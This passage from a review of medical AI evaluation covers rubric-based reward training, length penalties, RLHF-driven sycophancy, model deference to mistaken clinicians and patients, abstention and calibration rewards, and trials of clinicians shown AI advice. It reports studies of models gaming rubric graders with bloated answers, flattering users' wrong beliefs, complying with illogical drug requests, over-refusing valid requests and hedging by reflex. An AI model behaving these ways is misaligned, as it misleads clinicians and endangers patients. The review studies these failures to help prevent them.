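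Even with a better grader, problems remained because the rubrics were unbalanced. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% depended on being correct or leaving out unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using the strong grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. All three judges were language models and each setting had only one training run, but the judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

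*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar result to the way rubrics add up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted checklist for medical consultations. The model's score for covering the criteria on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

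This is the compensatory scoring problem from the benchmark section, but it is more serious here because a model in training can learn to exploit it. When the researchers gave credit only if a whole group of related criteria was satisfied, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges in such training also sometimes give high marks for information that the response does not contain.

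A vendor's reasoning scores are weak evidence if the judge that assigned them also supplied the model's training reward. MedAgent-R1's evaluation is stronger in this respect because GPT-5.5 and physicians judged the model's claims, and neither had supplied its training reward.

### Rewarding brevity

Clinicians have little time to read, and long outputs cost more to generate, so developers often reward shorter responses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula:

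R = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

Suppose γ, a small number, is 0.001 per token, and a group contains only the three responses that gave the 82-year-old the right dose. "He is over 80" takes 20 tokens and earns 0.98, the misstated rule takes 60 and earns 0.94, and the complete rationale takes 120 and earns 0.88. The average is 0.93, so the complete rationale has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. Once a model reliably gets the dose right, this reward distinguishes its responses only by length. The paper adds that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes performance worse, although its evidence is not specific to medicine.

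Some developers of medical models reward reasoning of a suitable length rather than the shortest possible response. *Med-U1* (2025) rewards reasoning close to the length a user requests, so a complex case can have a longer answer. For questions about medical images, *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) penalises reasoning with too many or too few steps, because very short reasoning may leave out essential parts of a diagnosis.

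There is little direct evidence on whether training models to be brief makes them omit clinical information. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit during training made the model's responses 42% shorter. Coverage of the HealthBench criteria fell only from 32.1 to 30.4, a difference similar to the variation between training runs. However, the responses from training with the full limit were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so there was plenty to cut. MedAgent-R1's small "conciseness" penalty applies to the number of searches, not words, and removing it made the explanations slightly worse.

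The clearest warning comes from the agents that were penalized 0.03 for each question. The penalty favored brevity in gathering information, and after training with the outcome reward, the agents asked fewer questions than before in all three simulated tasks. A vendor that trains a model to give short responses could check for the same effect by counting how many required facts, such as kidney function and interacting drugs, the model requests and reports before and after training.

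## Training experiments on agreeing with users and admitting uncertainty

Developers train commercial models on human preferences as well as on answer keys, graders and cited sources. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its scores then serve as the reward in further training. If these people favour agreement or a confident tone even slightly, training can strengthen that tendency in the model.

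Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's false beliefs. In decision support, the user is often a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind. A sycophantic system repeats that diagnosis with a fluent rationale, and the doctor may mistake it for independent confirmation.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases sycophancy. In the usual method, the odds that raters prefer one response to another depend on the difference between the two rewards. Training then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β measures how hard training pursues the reward. In the simplest case, all agreeing responses earn one reward and all correcting responses another, which gives

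odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (P ÷ (1 − P))^β

where P is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the agreeing response.

Suppose a model agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis 20% of the time before this training (odds of 0.25), and raters choose the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. Training raises agreement to 27% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 5. If raters had chosen the agreeing response in 40% of comparisons, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to 3%.

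Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user or to responses that correct them, using general-knowledge questions in which the user favours a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the others.

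Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. They derived how large the penalty should be but did not train a model with it. Using it in medicine would require software that can tell when a doctor's belief is false, which is often what the doctor is asking.

Confident wording also scores better than hedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters marked down hedged language but did not particularly favour emphatic language, and that reward models did the same. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses, and the reward models favoured the higher score whether the response was good or bad. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the accuracy of newer reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty.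 Training on such scores would push a model to write "clot" instead of "possible clot".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

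Training for a friendly manner can have a similar effect without any preference data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot responses in a warmer style and fine-tuned four open models and GPT-4o on them. The error rate on MedQA rose by 8.6 percentage points. The average rise across all four question sets was 7.4 points, or 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did little harm and sometimes helped, so warmth is the likely cause. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a vendor relying on those tests could easily miss the rise in errors.

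### Drug requests that make no sense

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write medical misinformation that they had the knowledge to recognise. They took 50 drugs with one generic and one brand name each and asked for text that treated the two names as different drugs. An example would be asking a model to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Earlier work by the same group had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

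The researchers then added a hint to the prompt that the model could refuse, and another to recall the facts about the drugs first.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 6% | 66%, without giving the correct reason |

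By itself, permission to refuse brought GPT-4o and GPT-4 above 60% but made little difference to the Llama models. These results suggest that the models had the relevant fact but prioritized the request. Hints are a fragile safeguard, however, because the prompt writer has to anticipate the kind of mistake.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. They then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. The small Llama model's rate rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. Refusals also increased for false requests about singers, writers and places, so the models had learned more than a list of drugs. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

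The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred examples can change this behaviour, although the two models that improved through training are small. All five models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current product would comply.

### When a clinician suggests the wrong diagnosis

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to daily practice. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, including GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model first worked on a case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

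The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, though some of that gain was probably copying. They included it 5.4 points less often when the list lacked it. In that case, GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

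The misleading clinicians also proposed harmful next steps, which experts graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest settings. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter kept 73% of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had proposed.

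In another test, a clinician disputed the model's diagnosis and gave reasons. A useful model would change a wrong diagnosis and keep a correct one.

| Model | Availability | Moved to the correct diagnosis when wrong | Moved to a plausible wrong diagnosis when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Open | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | Commercial | 86% | 46% |
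| GPT-5 with reasoning | Commercial | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking version | Open | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o gave in whether the clinician was right or wrong, so its agreement in this test is almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted most bad arguments but also rejected nearly three quarters of the good ones. A benchmark that counted only how often a model gives in would score GPT-5 as a great improvement over GPT-4o.

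When the clinician's input began with a simple statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three commercial models tested recovered the diagnoses they had missed because of misleading input, and they kept the benefit of expert input. This wording did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Lopez and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is training designed for consumer products, but they did not train any models.

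The clinician's rank also affects how often models agree. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 308 exam-style questions, each with a clinician's choice of answer attached. The table shows how often the models chose the clinician's answer when it was wrong. The first row is a baseline, calculated by dividing each model's error rate without a suggestion equally among the four wrong options.

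| Source of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Domain specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

A student's wrong answer had little or no effect, while a specialist's added about ten points for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o. Claude gave weight to the title without checking the content. Deferring to specialists helped when they were right, raising Claude's accuracy by 8.8 points, whereas a correct answer from a student lowered it by 4.2.

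Arguments changed GPT-4o's answers far more than professional titles did. A fabricated but plausible clinical argument turned 31% of its correct answers into the wrong one, and 39% when a senior clinician supplied the argument. Zhu and colleagues report these figures only for GPT-4o, so rates for newer models may differ. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, adding reasons to a wrong diagnosis made GPT-5 more likely to accept it but Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely, with Claude's acceptance rate falling from 74% to 43%.

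### Pushback without new evidence

A person can change a model's answer without offering any facts. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns in 1,391 cases. Seven of the nine models tested were open. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were the free versions the public was using at the time.

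On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Those rates leave out much of the harm, because the models often switched to a third diagnosis instead. Claude changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. Each lost about 12 points of accuracy on the MedQA cases.

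The study compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a medically trained version of the same model. Under the same pressure, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations, compared with 79% for the general model, and its accuracy fell by 17 points rather than 32. Medical training seems to help, but MedGemma still accepted an invented disease in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might do better with reasoning on.

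In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, which hospitals can run on their own servers, in 1.2 million trials using 500 questions from US government health websites. After answering correctly at first, the models gave way to a false claim in 7.0% of cases. The odds of this were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Rates ranged from 0.4% for gpt-oss-120b to 14.1% for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. However, gpt-oss-120b also scored every response. Its scores agreed well with human scores overall, but its own low rate would be more convincing if a separate judge had scored the responses.

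Ping and colleagues also put the verified answer in the models' instructions, as a retrieval system might. The rate after pushback fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so a link to the right guideline does not guarantee that the model will keep following it when a doctor objects.

### Why guessing pays

A model can earn a reward without knowing the answer by agreeing with the user or by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most tests give no points for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

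Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a dose. With one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing would still win at 5%. With a three-point penalty for errors, the guess is worth

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and abstaining wins. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the penalty is k, answering pays when

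p − (1 − p) × k > 0, which means p > k ÷ (k + 1)

A penalty of three therefore sets the threshold at 75%. To set a threshold t, the examiner charges t ÷ (1 − t) points per error, which is one point for 50% and nine for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of two for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

The same arithmetic applies in training. Suppose a group of eight responses to one question has four right answers, two wrong answers and two that say "I don't know". With an outcome reward of one or zero, the average is 0.5, so the wrong answers and the abstentions both have an advantage of −0.5 and training discourages them equally. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the average is −0.25. The right answers then have an advantage of +1.25, the abstentions +0.25 and the wrong answers −2.75, so training makes abstention more likely.

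Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as needed. A hospital might set a low threshold when a doctor wants a list of possible diagnoses and a high one when the doctor asks about a dose. This only works if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be correct, which would take further training.

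### Training models to abstain and to state their confidence

Training can make a model abstain more often when it is given a higher confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) showed this using 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 general questions that require combining facts. A model trained by an earlier method abstained at almost the same rate whatever the target was. None of the questions were medical, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

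A second approach has the model state its confidence as a number. The simplest reward subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%, so the model gets a higher average reward for stating its confidence accurately.

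Researchers check stated confidence with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a hypothetical system answers 80 of 100 dosing questions correctly. If it states 95% confidence every time, its calibration error is 15 percentage points. If it states 80% every time, the error is zero, but the doctor still cannot tell which 20 answers are wrong.

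*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) addresses that second weakness. The method calculates the cut-off for abstaining across a whole set of questions, at several levels of risk, and rewards each confidence score for being on the correct side. This should suit a hospital that wants to send the least certain cases to a pharmacist. Because the reward compares questions with one another, a displayed "90%" may not mean that nine in ten such answers are right. The vendor would have to check that separately.

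*CalibraRL* (2026) covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, as most clinical products do. It trains a model to answer or say "I don't know", and aims to reduce both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. The method estimates confidence from the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This takes little computation, but it could mislead in a case like the old discharge letter, because a dose that the model copies word for word may have very high token probabilities and still be wrong for the patient.

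A model can also abstain for different reasons. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested small open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families and scored "the question lacks the necessary information" separately from other refusals to answer. This distinction is useful in a clinic because a clinician can order a blood test if a creatinine result is missing, but would need to consult a specialist if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

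These methods change behaviour in the intended direction, but hospitals need more than results on mathematics or general questions. A vendor that uses one should report accuracy, calibration error and abstention rate on clinical cases, ideally at several thresholds. FDA's proposed benchmarking element on calibration and deferral would call for similar evidence.

### What caution costs

Training a model to refuse bad requests can make it refuse good ones. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their two models, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 valid requests and the small Llama model with 12. The researchers don't consider this over-rejection, because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic, but a doctor with a reasonable question still gets no answer in at least a quarter of cases. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a product team would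 want several hundred.

Abstaining withholds some correct answers even when the model's confidence estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose the invented dosing system has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 of its 100 questions, 80% on each of another 30, and 60% on each of the last 30.

| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
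| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 75% | 70 | 8 | 18 |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% prevents six more errors and withholds 24 more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who handles the unanswered questions. The higher threshold may be sensible if a pharmacist can check them the same morning, but if each one becomes a referral to a clinic with a three-month wait, some patients will come to harm in the meantime.

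A reward can include that price. If each deferral costs d points, answering pays when

p > (k − d) ÷ (k + 1)

With a penalty of three for a wrong answer and a penalty d of 0.4 for deferring, the confidence threshold for answering drops from 75% to 65%. A model trained with d at zero will refer too many patients because referrals carry no penalty, while setting d too high makes the model guess again.

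Blanket hedging is an easier way for a model to look cautious, but it helps no one. If every recommendation ends with advice to consult a specialist, doctors learn to skip that advice, even when it matters. A test for this would compare how often the system hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.

Deferral can also be the wrong response to real uncertainty. The 82-year-old who takes apixaban, hits his head and becomes drowsy may have a bleed or an infection. A model may be unable to determine which, but it can still conclude with near certainty that he needs a head scan now. A reward that scores only the diagnosis would teach the model to answer "I don't know" here, so the scoring has to give separate credit for recommending the urgent action.

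## Trials of clinicians who are shown AI advice and explanations

Criterion 4 and the EU's rules on human oversight both assume that a clinician who sees the basis of a recommendation can catch its errors. But the same explanation could also lead a doctor to accept a wrong dose. Trials can partly answer which effect is stronger, though the question is also part of an old argument about what makes medical software trustworthy.

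### Explanation against validated performance

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that accuracy, established by proper testing, matters more in medicine than explanation. Medicine already largely works this way. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital should ask how often the apixaban system gets the dose right in patients like its own, and an explanation adds little to that figure. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar position in 2021 and warned that explanations can mislead readers. The experiments on stated reasoning lend some support to that warning for LLMs, because a fluent rationale may have had no part in producing the dose.

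The opposing view focuses on the individual patient. If a system is right about 97 doses in 100, the doctor still has to decide whether this dose is one of the other three, and may have only the stated reasons to go on. If the rationale for the invented 82-year-old mentions his age and weight but not his creatinine, the doctor at least has a chance to notice the omission. The doctor also has to answer for the prescription, and a patient who asks why he bled needs a better explanation than that the system is usually right. Many physicians seem to agree. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that they are unlikely to adopt an LLM's conclusion in high-risk situations without a transparent justification.

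Those who put validation first can reply that reasons aren't useful just because people want them. Ordinary software can check for a missing creatinine result more reliably than a tired reader, and a hospital can test that check. Their opponents can answer that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect. Aspirin tablets always have the same contents, but a vendor may replace the model inside a product twice a year and doctors can ask it almost anything, so no validation study covers everything the product will do.

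The safety argument for explanations fails if doctors who see the AI's reasons miss as many wrong recommendations as doctors who don't. The argument from responsibility still holds, because doctors may owe patients reasons even if explanations never help them catch an error.

### Why average accuracy can hide harm

Advice can only help or harm where the clinician and the system disagree. If the clinician either keeps the original answer or switches to the system's, then

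change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the system is right × how often the clinician switches) − (share where only the clinician is right × how often the clinician switches)

Take 100 invented cases. In 20 of them only the system is right, and in 10 only the doctor is.

| What the doctor sees | Errors corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone; switches 60% of the time either way | 12 | 6 | +6 |
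| Persuasive explanation; switches 80% of the time either way | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Informative explanation; switches 80% of the time when the system is right, 40% when it is wrong | 16 | 4 | +12 |

The persuasive explanation raises doctors' average accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad, and it causes two more harmful switches than the answer alone. If a trial reports only the average, readers could mistake the explanation for a safety feature. Trials therefore need to measure separately how accurate doctors are when the advice is right, how many errors they catch when it is wrong, and how long they take.

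### Physicians with and without an LLM

The early trials measured the average effect of GPT-4 on physicians' scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, and the adjusted difference was about 2 points in GPT-4's favor. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the 95% confidence interval, −4 to 8 points, is compatible with some harm as well as some benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. In a later trial by Goh's group, 92 physicians made management decisions on five written cases, and access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points.

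One suggested reason for the first result was that physicians did not know how to prompt the model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the vignettes and scoring of the 2024 trial with a customised GPT-4. The system gave its own assessment, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each diagnosis. The 27 clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and the 43 who answered before seeing it averaged 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

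The 75% comes from the answers that the second group gave before consulting the AI, so that group's improvement includes any gain from a second look at the case. The comparison with the group that saw the AI first is stronger evidence because clinicians were randomly assigned to the two groups.

Two trials found larger gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly nephrologists, and showed GPT-5's suggestions to 53 of them. The other trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomised 60 physicians who had first taken a course on AI.

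| Trial | Score without the LLM | Score with the LLM | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 565 seconds without, 519 with; not a significant difference |
| Goh's management trial | – | 6.5 points higher | About 119 seconds longer with the LLM |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 631 seconds (AI first), 688 (AI second); not a significant difference |
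| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | No significant difference |
| Physicians trained in AI | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |

The results differ partly because the control groups had different resources. The control group in the nephrology trial had no competing resources, which makes a gain easier to find than in a trial where the control group could look things up. The nephrology cases were also much harder. Across the wider literature, LLM-assisted clinicians do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that effect sizes vary and that the risk of publication bias is substantial.

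Clinicians often ignored good advice. On its own, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 77.1% of the nephrology cases, about 20 percentage points more often than the clinicians who saw its suggestions. In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of these. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake. Better explanations might have persuaded more clinicians, but the trial did not vary the explanations to test this.

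The nephrology trial also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw one. Chance may explain the difference, or the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Either way, the 32-point rise within the AI group exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point gap between the groups is the better estimate.

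### Errors planted in the advice

Some of the most striking figures on automation bias come from radiology and predate LLMs. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

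In a randomised vignette study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the output of an AI model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Diagnostic accuracy fell, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect, as *AI Consilium* recounts. These explanations highlighted areas of an image but left the reader to infer how the model had interpreted them. A written rationale states that interpretation, so the result does not show how LLM explanations would affect clinicians.

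The clearest LLM trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

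Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice in three of the six vignettes. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) for reasoning and 18.3 points for the top-choice diagnosis. Both groups received sound advice in the other three vignettes. If the whole loss occurred in the flawed vignettes, it averaged about 28 points in each for reasoning and 37 for the top-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

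The trial is strong evidence that training alone does not protect physicians from flawed AI advice. But it had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

Bentegeac and colleagues report a much more reassuring result, with only 1 of 69 initially correct responses becoming wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include almost every initially correct response in the AI group. That group supplied roughly half of the trial's 556 evaluations, and a quarter of its first answers were right, which comes to about 70. GPT-5 must have agreed with many of these, so probably far fewer than 69 were followed by wrong advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well clinicians resist such advice.

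In Everett and colleagues' trial, using the AI as a second opinion lowered the score for final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8%) and raised it in 52. Eleven of the 12 drops were by a single point. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the 8% is closer to how often a fairly accurate model lowers scores when its output is unaltered.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of stated reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

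| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy in that format | Followed the diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points, not significant | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points, not significant | 65% for the first on the list | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

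Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall result, 7.2 points above the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the diagnosis was right, especially if the explanation contained a mistake. In those cases, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 94.0% of the diagnoses, compared with 81.2% in the group that saw the diagnosis alone.

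Some of the benefit also came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could account for much of the 7.2 points. When the researchers compared only cases where GPT-4 performed the same in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most, and a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The figures for errors caught rest on very few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 in the reasoning format and five when it gave a diagnosis alone.

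In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of an LLM's answers and its reasoning separately. Each of 28 physicians diagnosed five real cases of rare blood disease, saw ChatGPT-o1's ten suggested diagnoses and answered again, then read its reasoning and answered a third time. The list improved scores significantly, and the reasoning added no significant further gain. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians rarely improved, and reading the reasoning did not change that. This is only limited evidence of harm, because the researchers grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to lead anyone to it.

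In one dermatology study, written explanations helped physicians least. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians skin photographs and an AI prediction, with either a confidence score only, a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V. Top-choice accuracy rose by about 26 points with only the confidence score and 18 with the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays.

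That last result has drawn the most attention. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents clinical expertise as a firewall against bad advice. But the physicians named the right condition only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. At that rate, they would each have answered an average of 0.3 of those cases correctly without AI, or about 44 cases across all 153 physicians, divided among four displays.

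The study's 623 members of the public had the simpler task of telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Their accuracy started at 69.7%, so it had much further to fall. A correct AI prediction raised it by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points without one. A wrong prediction lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points without one. As in the invented example, a persuasive explanation made people switch their answers more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Medical students given the physicians' task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, so experience probably offers some protection, though this study cannot measure how much.

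A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for them, so the reasons could be plausible but were never the classifier's own reasoning. None of the trials described here kept the recommendation fixed and compared faithful with unfaithful rationales, a comparison that would show whether faithfulness itself helps clinicians.

Research on other kinds of medical AI is just as mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured by whether they agreed with correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* found that adding explanations to predictions did not significantly change clinicians' reliance or trust. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*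 reports that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally led clinicians to accept wrong advice. The review reports with more confidence that wrong recommendations substantially reduce performance.

On present evidence, then, written reasoning can help doctors accept good advice. The evidence that it helps them reject bad advice is weak.

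### Showing sources

Many clinical products link to guidelines and studies, partly on the assumption that doctors can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians gave an initial answer, saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then gave a final answer. The physicians saw no written rationale, and the researchers hid the names of the sources.

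Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, what they did depended heavily on whether they thought a passage supported it.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
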